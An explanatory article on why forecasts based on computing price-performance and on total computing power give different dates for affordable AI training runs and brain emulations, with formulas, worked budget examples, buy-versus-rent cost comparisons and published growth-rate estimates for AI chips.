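# Computing price-performance and total computing power: why they give different dates for affordable AI training runs and brain emulations

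## What price-performance and total computing power measure

Price-performance is the amount of computation a dollar buys. Total computing power is the maximum speed of a machine, a data centre or the world's stock of chips, regardless of what it cost to build. Both have grown roughly exponentially, and forecasters extrapolate these trends to estimate when people could first run computations that are not yet possible, such as training a far larger AI model or emulating a human brain in software.

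Forecasts from the two measures can differ by decades. The largest computations have grown faster than price-performance because organisations have also spent more on them each year. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on trends in AI, finds that the computation used in AI training runs has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and attributes most of that growth to increased spending. The trend in total computing power therefore predicts when the richest organisation will be able to do a computation, while the trend in price-performance predicts when a buyer with a fixed budget will be able to do it.

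### Operations, and operations per second

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers in floating-point form, which is similar to scientific notation. Multiplying two square matrices with a thousand rows each takes about two billion FLOP, because the product has a million entries and each entry takes a thousand multiplications and almost as many additions. FLOP measure the amount of computation, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures a machine's speed. One H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At that speed, it would multiply the two matrices in about two millionths of a second.

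A real job takes longer than the chip's peak speed suggests, because the chip also spends time moving data, which a count of operations leaves out. The share of peak speed that the job reaches is called its utilisation. Peak speed also depends on precision, the number of bits used for each number. A chip does more operations per second on numbers with fewer bits, so two speeds are comparable only at the same precision.

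Writers often use "FLOPs" for both a number of operations and a number of operations per second. The forum post *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs"* proposes dropping the term, and the discussion below it includes an example of the confusion. Training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. One commenter points out that this number cannot be a speed, since the fastest supercomputer of the time reached only about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Dividing the total by a speed gives a time. At its peak speed, the supercomputer would need 10⁵ seconds, a little over a day. A human brain would take about three years at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which the commenter gives as a typical estimate (give or take a few factors of ten).

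A training run is the computation in which a developer adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by passing a large body of data through it. Its size is measured in total FLOP, which a developer can complete in a month on many chips or in a year on a twelfth as many. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the run that produced OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first to pass 10²⁵ FLOP.

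Whole brain emulation is so far only a proposal. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe it as scanning a particular brain in detail and using the scan to build a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. In their terms, a simulation reproduces outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes. An emulation requires a certain computing speed, which the machine must sustain for as long as the emulation runs. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, assumes one emulation running in real time and adds that a slower one needs proportionally less computing power, so an emulation running at a tenth of real time needs a tenth of the speed.

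"Total computing power" is also ambiguous unless it is clear whose chips are included. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, or roughly 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at 16 bits. Analysts measure capacity in H100-equivalents because data centres mix chips of different makes and ages. The world's stock of chips is larger, but no single buyer can use all of it on one problem.

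### What a dollar buys

Price-performance is measured in FLOP/s per dollar of hardware bought or in FLOP per dollar of machine time, depending on the kind of requirement. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, shows how to approximate the second from the first. It starts with a chip that does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and costs about $40,000, which is 2.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so each dollar of the purchase price yields about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in a year, which *GATE* rounds up to 10¹⁸. This calculation assumes the chip never idles and leaves out the cost of electricity and the building.

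In either form, the same identity holds:

**computing power obtained = money spent × price-performance**

Pilz and colleagues write the compute budget as a function of investment, b = f(i), where b is in operations and i is in dollars. Multiplying investment by price-performance instead assumes that the hundred-thousandth chip costs as much as the first and is as useful. In practice, bulk discounts lower the cost per chip, while wiring a huge cluster together raises it. Neither effect is likely to matter much for estimates that span factors of a thousand or more.

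Computing power is the product of spending and price-performance, so their growth factors multiply. If spending grows 1.9-fold a year and price-performance grows 1.49-fold, computing power grows 2.83-fold. That is growth of 183%, whereas adding the separate growth rates of 90% and 49% would give only 139%. For a total in FLOP, the length of the run can be a further factor. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on an older AI forecast, calculates the growth of "real compute" this way, from spending, computation per dollar and the length of training runs.

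The same total can also be broken down into the speed of each chip, the number of chips and the training time. Epoch AI estimated that these grew by factors of 1.41, 1.69 and 1.53 a year, respectively. Multiplied together, these factors give growth of about 3.6-fold a year, but the training totals themselves grew 4.17-fold. The two rates differ because many models lack a figure for at least one of the three factors. Among models with all three on record, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, close to the directly measured rate.

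A quantity that grows by the same factor every year grows exponentially, and it has a constant doubling time:

doubling time = log 2 / log(yearly growth factor)

A quantity that grows 1.49-fold a year doubles in 1.74 years and rises tenfold in 5.8 years. One that grows 1.9-fold a year doubles in 1.08 years, or 13 months. When growth factors multiply, the reciprocals of their doubling times add. If spending doubles every 1.08 years and price-performance doubles every 1.74 years, computing power therefore doubles every 0.67 years, or eight months.

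### The first-possible date and the affordable date

Let C be the requirement, p(t) the price-performance in year t, and S(t) the most that any one organisation spends on a single computation in that year. The organisation's money buys S(t) · p(t) of computing power. The first-possible date is therefore the year in which

S(t) · p(t) = C

A buyer whose budget stays at B gets there when

B · p(t) = C

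and that year is the affordable date for B. The years between the two dates are the affordability lag. The units have to match: a total in FLOP goes with FLOP per dollar, a speed with FLOP/s per dollar.

Forecasters have solved both equations, but usually only one in any given forecast. In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra asked, according to Epoch AI's summary, when an AI project might be able to attain the computation to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She combined falling prices with a growing willingness to spend, so her answer is a first-possible date. Sandberg solves the second equation by looking for the year in which computing power per dollar, times a project's budget, meets the requirement of an emulation. He draws the budget at random between $1 million and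 $1 billion, and he credits the idea of looking for this intersection to the philosopher Toby Ord. Sandberg and Bostrom's "earliest possible date" for a given amount of money is an affordable date, not a first-possible date.

Both equations work for trends of any shape. With constant growth rates they have simple solutions. Let K be the cost of the computation at today's prices, S₀ the leader's spending today, s the yearly growth factor of that spending, and g the yearly growth factor of price-performance. Then, in years from now,

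first-possible date = log(K / S₀) / log(s · g)

affordable date = log(K / B) / log(g)

The lag is the difference between the two, but there is a shorter way to it. On the first-possible date the computation costs exactly what the leader is spending. From then on its price halves once in every doubling time of price-performance, and the buyer has to wait until it has come down to B. The number of halvings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets:

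**affordability lag = doubling time of p × log₂(S at the first-possible date / B)**

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap provides a check on this formula. They estimated that price-performance rises tenfold every 6.4 years based on data from ordinary computers, or every 3.7 years based on data from supercomputers. Their dates assume a budget of $1 million, and they subtract 19.1 or 11.1 years for a budget of $1 billion. A thousandfold increase in budget is three tenfold steps, so the formula gives 19.2 or 11.1 years. The difference of 0.1 years in the first figure is presumably due to rounding.

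### A $100 billion computation

Suppose the hardware for a computation would cost $100 billion at today's prices. The leading organisation spends $10 billion on its largest machine and multiplies that amount by 1.9 each year, while a university laboratory has $1 million. Price-performance grows by a factor of 1.49 each year. These rates are illustrative, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports the 1.9 figure for annual growth in the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, and Epoch AI reports the 1.49 figure for the price-performance of AI chips sold since 2023.

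The leader has a tenth of the computing power it needs. Its computing power grows 2.83-fold a year, so it has enough after 2.2 years (log 10 / log 2.83). By then its budget has risen to about $41 billion, and the price of the hardware has fallen from $100 billion to the same amount.

The laboratory is short by a factor of 100,000, and only falling prices can close the gap, which takes log 100,000 / log 1.49 = 28.9 years. The lag is thus 26.7 years. The formula gives the same result, since $41 billion is about 41,000 times $1 million, or 15.3 price halvings at 1.74 years each. For other buyers, each tenfold increase in budget shortens the wait by 5.8 years. A company with $1 billion waits about 11.5 years, and a private person with $10,000 waits about 40.

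Now suppose that the leader's spending grows at some other rate and everything else stays as it was.

| Yearly growth of the leader's spending | First-possible date (years from now) | Affordable date for $1 million (years from now) | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 28.9 | 23.1 |
| 1.9-fold | 2.2 | 28.9 | 26.7 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.4 | 28.9 | 27.5 |

Faster growth in spending brings the first-possible date forward but doesn't change the affordable date, since S does not appear in B · p(t) = C. The lag between the two dates therefore widens. Faster progress at the frontier doesn't mean that the laboratory will be able to afford the computation sooner, at least if the speed-up came from spending.

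Pilz and colleagues reach a related conclusion. They describe an "access effect", in which rising efficiency lets a growing number of actors train an AI model of a given performance, beginning with the largest investors and ending with individuals. Their basic model holds each actor's investment constant. When they let the largest investors increase their spending faster than everyone else, the gap widens between what those investors' AI models and other actors' AI models can do at a given time. The affordability lag is instead a gap in years for one fixed computation. Pilz and colleagues also include better algorithms in their measure of efficiency, and better algorithms lower C itself.

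The fixed column in the table assumes that the leader's spending has no effect on price-performance. This may well be false, since large orders help pay for new factories and chip designs. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* counts economies of scale among the causes of falling prices. But a rush of orders can also keep prices up for a while. If heavy spending made price-performance double every year, the laboratory's wait would fall from 28.9 years to 16.6, while the leader's would fall only from 2.2 years to 1.7.

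An error in the estimated number of operations also changes the laboratory's date more than the leader's. If the computation needs ten times as many operations as estimated, the leader must wait another 2.2 years and the laboratory another 5.8.

The two dates also need the trends to last for very different lengths of time. The leader's date needs a little over two years of growth in spending and price-performance. Spending could not grow that fast for long, since ten years of 1.9-fold annual growth would turn $10 billion into about $6 trillion, and Cotra's forecast caps it at 1% of the largest country's GDP. The laboratory's date needs price-performance to keep growing at the same rate for 29 years, until a dollar buys 100,000 times as much computation as today. *GATE* allows no more growth than that, since it starts at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar per year and puts the physical ceiling at 10²³.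 It bases the ceiling on rough bounds on the energy that an operation needs and on the price of energy, and warns that other bottlenecks may limit growth first. Cotra's forecast allows ten times as much improvement, with prices levelling off after a millionfold fall. If growth slows on the way to a ceiling like *GATE*'s, $1 million will buy the computation well after year 29, or never.

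## Stating the computation, the buyer and the time allowed

The $100 billion example began with a known price and known budgets. Most questions about future computations are vaguer, such as when an ordinary laboratory could train a large language model or when someone could afford to emulate a human brain. To answer with a date, a forecaster has to decide how much computation the job takes and over what period, who pays for it, whether that buyer owns or rents the chips, and how long the buyer can wait for the result. Most of these choices can move the date by three years or more, and the choice of buyer can move it by decades.

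### Total work and sustained speed

A training run requires a certain total number of operations. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a publicly funded Swiss language model, puts the total for training the 70-billion-parameter version at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP. About 540 H100s could do that in a year at 40% of peak speed, and about 6,500 could do it in a month. Both plans take 4.7 million chip-hours, so a developer that pays by the chip-hour would pay about the same for either.

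A real-time emulation requires a certain computing speed, and the total number of operations depends on how long it runs. At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, an arbitrary figure within the range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ that the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) quotes from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, an hour of emulation takes 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP and a year takes 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The number of operations used to train Apertus would run this emulation for 78 days.

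One project can have both kinds of requirement. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* notes that researchers often have to fit a brain model to experimental data before they can run it, which can itself take a lot of computation. The report estimates only the computation needed to run the model. A forecast based on those estimates gives the year when a buyer could run a finished emulation, but the buyer may not be able to afford to produce one until later.

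An emulation also needs enough memory to hold the state of the brain for as long as it runs. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* sets out the economist Robin Hanson's reasoning that an emulation running twice as fast as another needs about twice the computing power but about the same amount of memory. Slowing an emulation down can therefore save less money than the drop in computing power suggests. Suppose the emulation above needs 100 terabytes. Running it in real time takes 2,500 H100s at 40% utilisation, which hold 200 terabytes at 80 gigabytes each. At half of real time, 1,250 chips provide exactly the speed and memory it needs. At a tenth of real time, 250 chips would be fast enough but would hold only 20 terabytes, so the buyer still needs 1,250 chips or some cheaper, slower kind of memory. A forecaster who divided the cost by ten along with the speed would get a date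 about four years too early, if price-performance grows 49% a year. In real time, speed is likely to be the harder requirement to meet, so a forecast can often leave memory out, but doing so is riskier the slower the emulation runs.

### The buyer's budget

Four budgets cover most of the relevant cases: $10,000 for a private person, $1 million for a university laboratory, $100 million for a firm, and billions of dollars for a state or a large AI company. Recent projects show roughly what each budget can buy at a rental price of about $3 an hour for an H100.

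- **A person.** Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who trained a language model slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-2 in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73. The original run cost about $43,000 in 2019.
- **A laboratory.** *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes five Romanian language models that took 9.06 × 10²¹ FLOP and 5,682 hours of H100 time, or about $17,000. A laboratory with $1 million could pay for almost sixty such projects. It could not pay for Apertus, which would cost about $14 million at the same price.
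- **A firm.** The developer Reflection used about 10,500 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips for four weeks in one stage of training its Beam model, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). That is about 7 million chip-hours. At the $9.50 an hour that Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* gives as one cloud company's list price for the closely related B300, it comes to $67 million, though a customer of that size would expect a discount.
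- **A state or a large AI company.** Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a large AI data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. A budget of $10 billion would build a little under a quarter of a gigawatt.

An "ordinary actor" could be any of the first three. At 49% a year, the person can afford the same computation 23 years after the firm. Sandberg drew the budgets of emulation projects from a range of $1 million to $1 billion, and even that range corresponds to a 17-year difference in dates. Two forecasters who agree about every trend can still disagree by a generation because one has a graduate student in mind and the other a pharmaceutical company. Facts about computing won't settle that disagreement, so forecasters have to state how much the buyer can spend.

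A forecast also has to state what the budget covers. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, studied the full cost of developing four large models, including GPT-4. Research staff, including their shares in the company, accounted for 29–49% of that cost. With experiments, failed attempts and later adjustments included, development used 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as the final training run, with a median of 2.2. If a firm has $100 million for the whole project and spends 40% of it on staff, it has about $27 million for the final run at the median ratio. Counting all $100 million towards that run would make the forecast date more than three years too early.

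Inflation matters less, but its effect grows over a long forecast. The 49% growth rate is in constant 2025 dollars, and Epoch AI puts the rate at 45% without adjusting for inflation. In the $100 billion example, the laboratory's 29-year wait assumes that its budget keeps up with inflation. If the budget stays at $1 million without adjustment, the wait is 31 years.

### Buying or renting an H100

A buyer can own chips or pay for them by the hour. To compare the two, convert both into FLOP per dollar. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so at 40% utilisation it does about 3.96 × 10¹⁴. Epoch AI puts its 2025 purchase price at $26,000. Over four years, or 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds, the chip does 5.0 × 10²² FLOP:

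bought: 5.0 × 10²² FLOP / $26,000 = 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar

In one rented hour it does 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP:

rented: 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP / $3 = 4.75 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar

Buying chips seems to cost a quarter as much as renting them. If price-performance improves by 49% a year, a fourfold difference in cost equals about three and a half years of progress. For the same buyer, a forecast that starts from a chip's purchase price will therefore give a date about three and a half years earlier than one that starts from the rental price.

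Much of the gap arises because the $26,000 covers only the chip or the module it sits on. A chip also needs a server, with ordinary processors, memory and connections to other chips, and the servers need a network. Cottier and colleagues compared the prices of complete Nvidia servers with those of the chips inside them and found that the servers cost 1.64 times as much on average. For the H100, a cost breakdown from another source implies a factor of about 1.4. The network multiplies the cost by a further 1.23, so an H100 in a working cluster costs between $45,000 and $52,000.

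Electricity adds about $5,000 per H100 over four years, at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre at peak load draws 2.44 times as much power as its AI chips alone, because of the rest of the servers, the network, cooling and losses. That makes about 1.7 kilowatts per chip, though the estimate is for newer Nvidia systems and fits the H100 only roughly.

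| What the buyer pays for | Cost per H100-hour | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Chip alone, kept for four years | $0.74 | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Chip, server, network and electricity, four years | $1.42–1.64 | 0.9–1.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| Rented hour | $3.00 | 4.75 × 10¹⁷ |

The owner's advantage has shrunk from fourfold to about twofold. This agrees with Cottier and colleagues, who found that training runs cost about twice as much on average at cloud prices as on the developer's own hardware. The middle row still leaves out the building, technicians and interest. Epoch AI's model of a very large company's data centre includes all of these, and an earlier version based on H100 servers came to $10.8 million a year per megawatt. At roughly 1.2 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the equipment, that is about $1.50 an hour. This is within the table's range despite the extra items, perhaps because the hardware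 lasts longer in the model. For a one-gigawatt site with newer chips, the yearly cost is $8.5 billion on the model's standard assumptions, about $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

An owner gets these prices only by keeping the chips busy. A cluster that is idle half the time delivers half as much computation per dollar, whereas a renter stops paying when the job ends. At a rent of $3 an hour, an owner needs about two years of constant use to recover the cost of the cluster, ignoring the chips' resale value. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports a Chinese quote of 3.4 million yuan for a whole H100 machine that rents for at most 85,000 yuan a month, so recovering its cost would take at least 40 months. SMM cautions that one quote does not represent the market.

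Owners also need far more money up front than the job uses. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, while the final run used only about $40 million in hardware depreciation and energy. A firm with $100 million could have afforded the run but not the hardware. Renting avoids this problem if a cluster of the right size is available, which was not a safe assumption in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

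Both conversions depend on utilisation, and 40% is a middling figure. *Mecellem Models* (2026), on Turkish legal language models, reports 19–21% on H100s at a public supercomputer in Barcelona. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) reports speeds on other public European machines that imply 32–40% for all but the smallest model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reaches 56%, and cites a test in which the H100 reached only about 80% of its advertised peak on matrix multiplication alone, so no real job will get close to 100%. Going from 20% to 56% has the same effect as 2.6 years of falling prices. Utilisation depends on the size of the model as well as the skill of the team. In *Neurograf v1*, four H100s reached their highest utilisation on the medium-sized models and had lower utilisation on the smallest and largest.

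At the rental price and 40% utilisation, the four budgets buy the following:

| Buyer | Budget | Total work (FLOP) | Speed sustained for one year (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | $10,000 | 4.75 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Laboratory | $1 million | 4.75 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Firm | $100 million | 4.75 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| State or large AI company | $10 billion | 4.75 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |

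The last row is only a guide, because a buyer on that scale would build its own data centre and get perhaps twice as much computation. The last column depends on the duration. The firm could run the 10¹⁸ FLOP/s emulation for a year and a half, and the laboratory could run it for five and a half days.

### How long the job may take

A buyer with a fixed sum to spend on hardware can start now on a slow machine or wait for a faster one. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a December 1999 paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and other astronomers at the University of Arizona, calculates when waiting is the better choice. The paper is written half in jest, but its mathematics is sound.

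Suppose the job would take N years on the machine that the money buys today. Let r be the continuous growth rate of price-performance, which is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. After a wait of w years, the same money buys a machine e^(rw) times as fast, and the job finishes

w + N · e^(−rw)

years from now. The first term is the time spent waiting and the second is the time spent computing. Each extra bit of waiting adds the same amount to the first term and takes rN · e^(−rw) times as much off the second. At w = 0 that factor is rN, so waiting brings the finish forward only if rN is greater than 1:

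**waiting pays if N > 1/r**

The best time to start is when the two effects cancel out, at w = ln(rN)/r. A computation started then takes exactly 1/r, whatever its size. Gottbrath and colleagues assumed that computing power at a given price doubles every 18 months, which makes 1/r about 26 months. On that assumption, a job that would take 41.2 months if started at once should start after a year's wait, and it then finishes 3.25 months sooner. With growth of 49% a year, r is 0.40 and 1/r is 2.5 years.

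A laboratory can finish a slow brain emulation sooner by waiting to buy its machine. Suppose it wants one year of emulated life and can afford a machine that runs at a tenth of real time. If it starts today, it finishes in ten years. If it waits three and a half years, the same money buys a machine four times as fast, which we assume has enough memory. That machine does the job in two and a half years, so the laboratory finishes six years from today.

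A forecast should therefore state how long the run may take. A laboratory that must have its answer within a month of starting needs a machine thirty times as fast as a laboratory that allows 30 months. At 49% growth a year, it has to start eight and a half years later and gets its answer about six years later.

Developers of AI models face a slightly different problem, because they want the most computation by a given deadline. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) shows that the best run length is the same. Delaying the start allows the hardware to improve at the rate r but leaves less time to use it. With L years left, a short delay shortens the remaining time by a fraction 1/L per year of delay, so the gain and the loss balance when L = 1/r. At the paper's hardware rate of 0.281 per year, no run should last longer than about 3.6 years.

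Their limit falls to 1.2 years if algorithms also improve during the wait, since a developer mostly has to choose its algorithms at the start, and to 6.5 months if budgets grow too. A developer that can add new chips during the run doesn't have to wait for a bigger budget, so its limit is 10.2 months. Epoch AI has since updated the calculation for hardware and algorithms, with hardware improving 1.35-fold and algorithms threefold a year, and gets 8.6 months. Training runs for the largest language models have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and would reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

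So the longest sensible run is 2.5 years at one growth rate and less than nine months at another, mainly because the two limits assume different requirements. If a run needs a fixed number of operations, waiting helps only because hardware gets cheaper, but if it needs to produce a model of a given quality, waiting also helps because algorithms improve. Karpathy's $73 model had a quality requirement, since he matched GPT-2's performance and didn't need to repeat its operations.

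One objection is that developers rarely work to a fixed deadline and are often willing to let a run continue. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many developers start at different times, and that in any quarter the one whose run is closest to the best length will release the model trained with the most computation. They also expect real runs to be shorter than the limits they calculate, because uncertainty about future hardware discourages long commitments and because large clusters break down.

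A more serious weakness is the assumption of smooth growth. *Simulations* (2012), which makes the same waiting argument for physicists, notes that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will fail at some point. The advice can go wrong even before then. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth of price-performance, 36% to 66% a year, gives a 1/r of 2.0 to 3.3 years. Within the period the estimate covers, price-performance grew about 6% a year until mid-2024 and then about doubled each year, rates that would make 1/r 17 years and 1.4 years. A buyer in 2023 who knew only the average would have waited more than a year for almost no improvement in price-performance.

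Renters pay by the chip-hour, so a thousand chips for a day cost the same as one chip for a thousand days. Sevilla and colleagues note that a renter with a deadline should therefore wait until almost the end and then use many chips at once. This works only if spare chips are available and rents are falling. But according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news report, the price of an hour on an H100 rose from just under $2 in January 2026 to nearly $3 in August. A laboratory that put off its run over that period would have got about a third less computation for its money.

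## Estimating how fast computation gets cheaper

Once the computation and the buyer are fixed, the affordable date depends on how fast price-performance grows. Published estimates of its doubling time run from 1.5 to 4.4 years. A thousandfold fall in price takes ten doublings, which is 15 years at the fastest estimate and 44 at the slowest. Researchers mostly agree about what chips can do and roughly what they cost, but differ over which chips to include, at what precision to measure speed, and whose price to use.

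### From a list of chips to a growth rate

To measure price-performance over time, a researcher lists chips with their dates, peak speeds and prices, and divides each chip's speed by its price. The researcher then fits an exponential curve to the results, usually by taking their natural logarithms and finding the best-fitting straight line. The line's slope is r, the continuous growth rate used to calculate when to wait for a faster machine.

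Estimates of price-performance need chip prices, but Nvidia rarely publishes them for its best data-centre chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected data on 102 chips for *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* but had to leave about a third out of their per-dollar estimates because they had no reliable price for them. Other series use reported transaction prices, the maker's production cost or hourly rent, which can differ severalfold for the same chip.

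Constant-dollar estimates also require a price index. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses the US consumer price index because no comprehensive index exists for AI goods. Adjusting by consumer prices compares computing with what else the money could have bought, which suits a buyer whose budget keeps pace with inflation. Adjusting by chip prices would cancel out the fall in chip prices that the series is meant to measure.

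Precision affects the estimates more than inflation does. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, so growth looks faster when newer chips are measured with fewer bits. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, includes this effect. One version compares 19 trillion operations per second on a 2016 chip, using 16-bit numbers, with 20,000 trillion on a 2024 chip, using 4-bit numbers. That is a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138% a year. But a factor of four comes from the shorter numbers, and a factor of two from "sparsity", a shortcut that works only if at least two of every four numbers are zero. Without these two factors, speed grows 84% a year, and price-performance grows more slowly because the newer chip has a higher price. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue against extrapolating a trend that depends on using fewer bits, because the number of bits can't keep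 falling.

A price-performance trend fitted to every GPU model on the market gives a card that hardly anyone bought as much weight as the H100. Weighting by sales fixes this, but the result then also depends on what the largest customers chose to buy.

### The long record

In a 2001 study of the long history of computing, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that price-performance doubled every 1.6 years, or grew 54% a year, according to Epoch AI's 2022 survey of earlier work. AI Impacts estim
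ated much slower growth for ordinary processors since 1940, at tenfold every 7.7 years, or 35% a year. Part of the gap may come from the units, since Nordhaus counted instructions per second and AI Impacts counted floating-point operations.

The evidence for both ends of the published range is weak. The 1.5-year estimate came from the Median Group, which has since corrected errors that Epoch AI found in its work. The 4.4-year estimate comes from Bergal's 2019 analysis of 32-bit speed. Bergal also got 1.8 years for a particular kind of 16-bit operation, but Epoch AI considers the nine data points behind that figure too few to trust.

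For its own estimate, Epoch AI combined two datasets covering 470 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that now do most of the world's AI computing, released between 2006 and 2021. Their 32-bit speed per dollar grew 33% a year, doubling every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72). Among the 26 models that machine-learning researchers commonly used, it doubled every 2.07 years, but the interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years easily includes the rate for all 470. Among the best-value GPUs of each month, it doubled every 2.95 years.

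Epoch AI suspected that the 2.07-year figure partly reflected researchers moving to better chips, and settled on 2.5 years as the underlying rate. This matters for a forecast because a laboratory can gain only once from switching from mediocre chips to the best available. After that, its price-performance can improve only as fast as the best chips do.

### Nvidia's data-centre chips since 2007

Del Sozzo and colleagues include only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, the standard chips for AI, and find a faster rate. From 2007 to 2025, 16-bit speed grew 62% a year and release prices grew 15% a year, so speed per dollar grew 41% a year, or 50% with sparsity. At 32 bits, speed per dollar grew 31% a year, or 40% with sparsity. These figures are not adjusted for inflation; adjusting for inflation of 2.5% a year would raise the 41% to 44%.

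Price-performance has improved much more slowly for 64-bit arithmetic, which some scientific simulations need. Nvidia has given up 64-bit units to make room for AI features, and among chips with few such units, 64-bit speed per dollar grew only 5% a year. The 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips peaked in 2022 with the H100.

Epoch AI's studies of machine-learning hardware estimate that 16-bit speed per dollar grows 30% a year, while Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate 41%. The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI's list of hardware is more varied, and partly because the two groups treat Tensor Cores differently. Nvidia introduced these units, which specialize in multiplying matrices, in 2017. Epoch AI fits separate trends to chips' ordinary speed and their Tensor Core speed, so the jump from one to the other doesn't count as growth. Del Sozzo and colleagues fit a single trend and count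 the jump, because the two kinds of unit compete for space on the same chip.

The single trend seems to describe correctly what AI developers got for their money, but it is a riskier guide to the next 20 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit hardware and Tensor Cores together raised speed about tenfold. Growth of 41% a year over 18 years multiplies price-performance by about 470. If a factor of ten came from a change that designers can't repeat, the remaining 47-fold gain is only 24% a year, a doubling time of 3.2 years. Forecasting growth of 41% a year therefore means assuming that designers will find other tricks of the same size, which they may well do.

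Some estimates that seem to disagree are nearly equal once converted to the same measure. Del Sozzo and colleagues contrast their results with those of Baily and colleagues, who found that the price of a given computing speed fell 24% a year. After a 24% fall in price, a dollar buys 1/0.76, or 1.32, times as much computing speed. Speed per dollar therefore grew 32% a year, almost the same as the 31% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found at 32 bits.

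### The chips that buyers chose

Epoch AI's newest series follows spending, quarter by quarter, on 24 kinds of AI chip from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter it divides the combined performance of all the chips sold by the total that buyers paid for them:

**performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)**

To compare chips that use different number formats, Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the format's bit length. An H100 at its 2025 price gives 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 16 / $26,000, or about 6.1 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar. The average dollar bought slightly less than that in early 2023 and 2.3 times as much by the end of 2025.

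The fitted growth rate is 49% a year, but the first and last of the 12 quarters alone imply 40%. The fit is steeper because average performance per dollar dipped during 2023, as H100s came to dominate sales, and then climbed quickly once Nvidia's Blackwell generation arrived. By the last quarter, two Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300, accounted for four fifths of spending. Falling prices raised the H100's own performance per dollar by only about 8% a year, so nearly all the improvement went to buyers who could get the newer chips.

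The choice of number format also affects the result. The US export rules that introduced the bit-operations measure use the highest value among the formats a chip supports. For most chips the format makes no difference, because halving the bits doubles the speed. Nvidia's B300 is an exception. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, it does 4,500 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, or 36,000 trillion bit-operations, and 14,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers, or 56,000 trillion bit-operations. Epoch AI seems to use the 4-bit figure for the closely related GB300, because it lists that chip at 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100, and the 8-bit figure would make it only about 120 times.

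A developer who trains with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers doesn't get that extra speed. Scaling the GB300's speed down by 36/56 and refitting the line to Epoch AI's quarterly data lowers the estimated growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year. This is close to Del Sozzo and colleagues' estimate of 41%, though the two estimates cover different periods and only one adjusts for inflation. For a job that needs at least 8 bits, 40% is therefore better supported than 49%.

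| Series | Period | What it counts | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all GPUs | 2006–2021 | 32-bit speed, each model equal | 33% | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI, machine-learning GPUs | 2006–2021 | 32-bit speed, each model equal | 40% | 2.1 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | 16-bit speed, each Nvidia model equal | 41% | 2.0 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | 32-bit speed, each Nvidia model equal | 31% | 2.5 |
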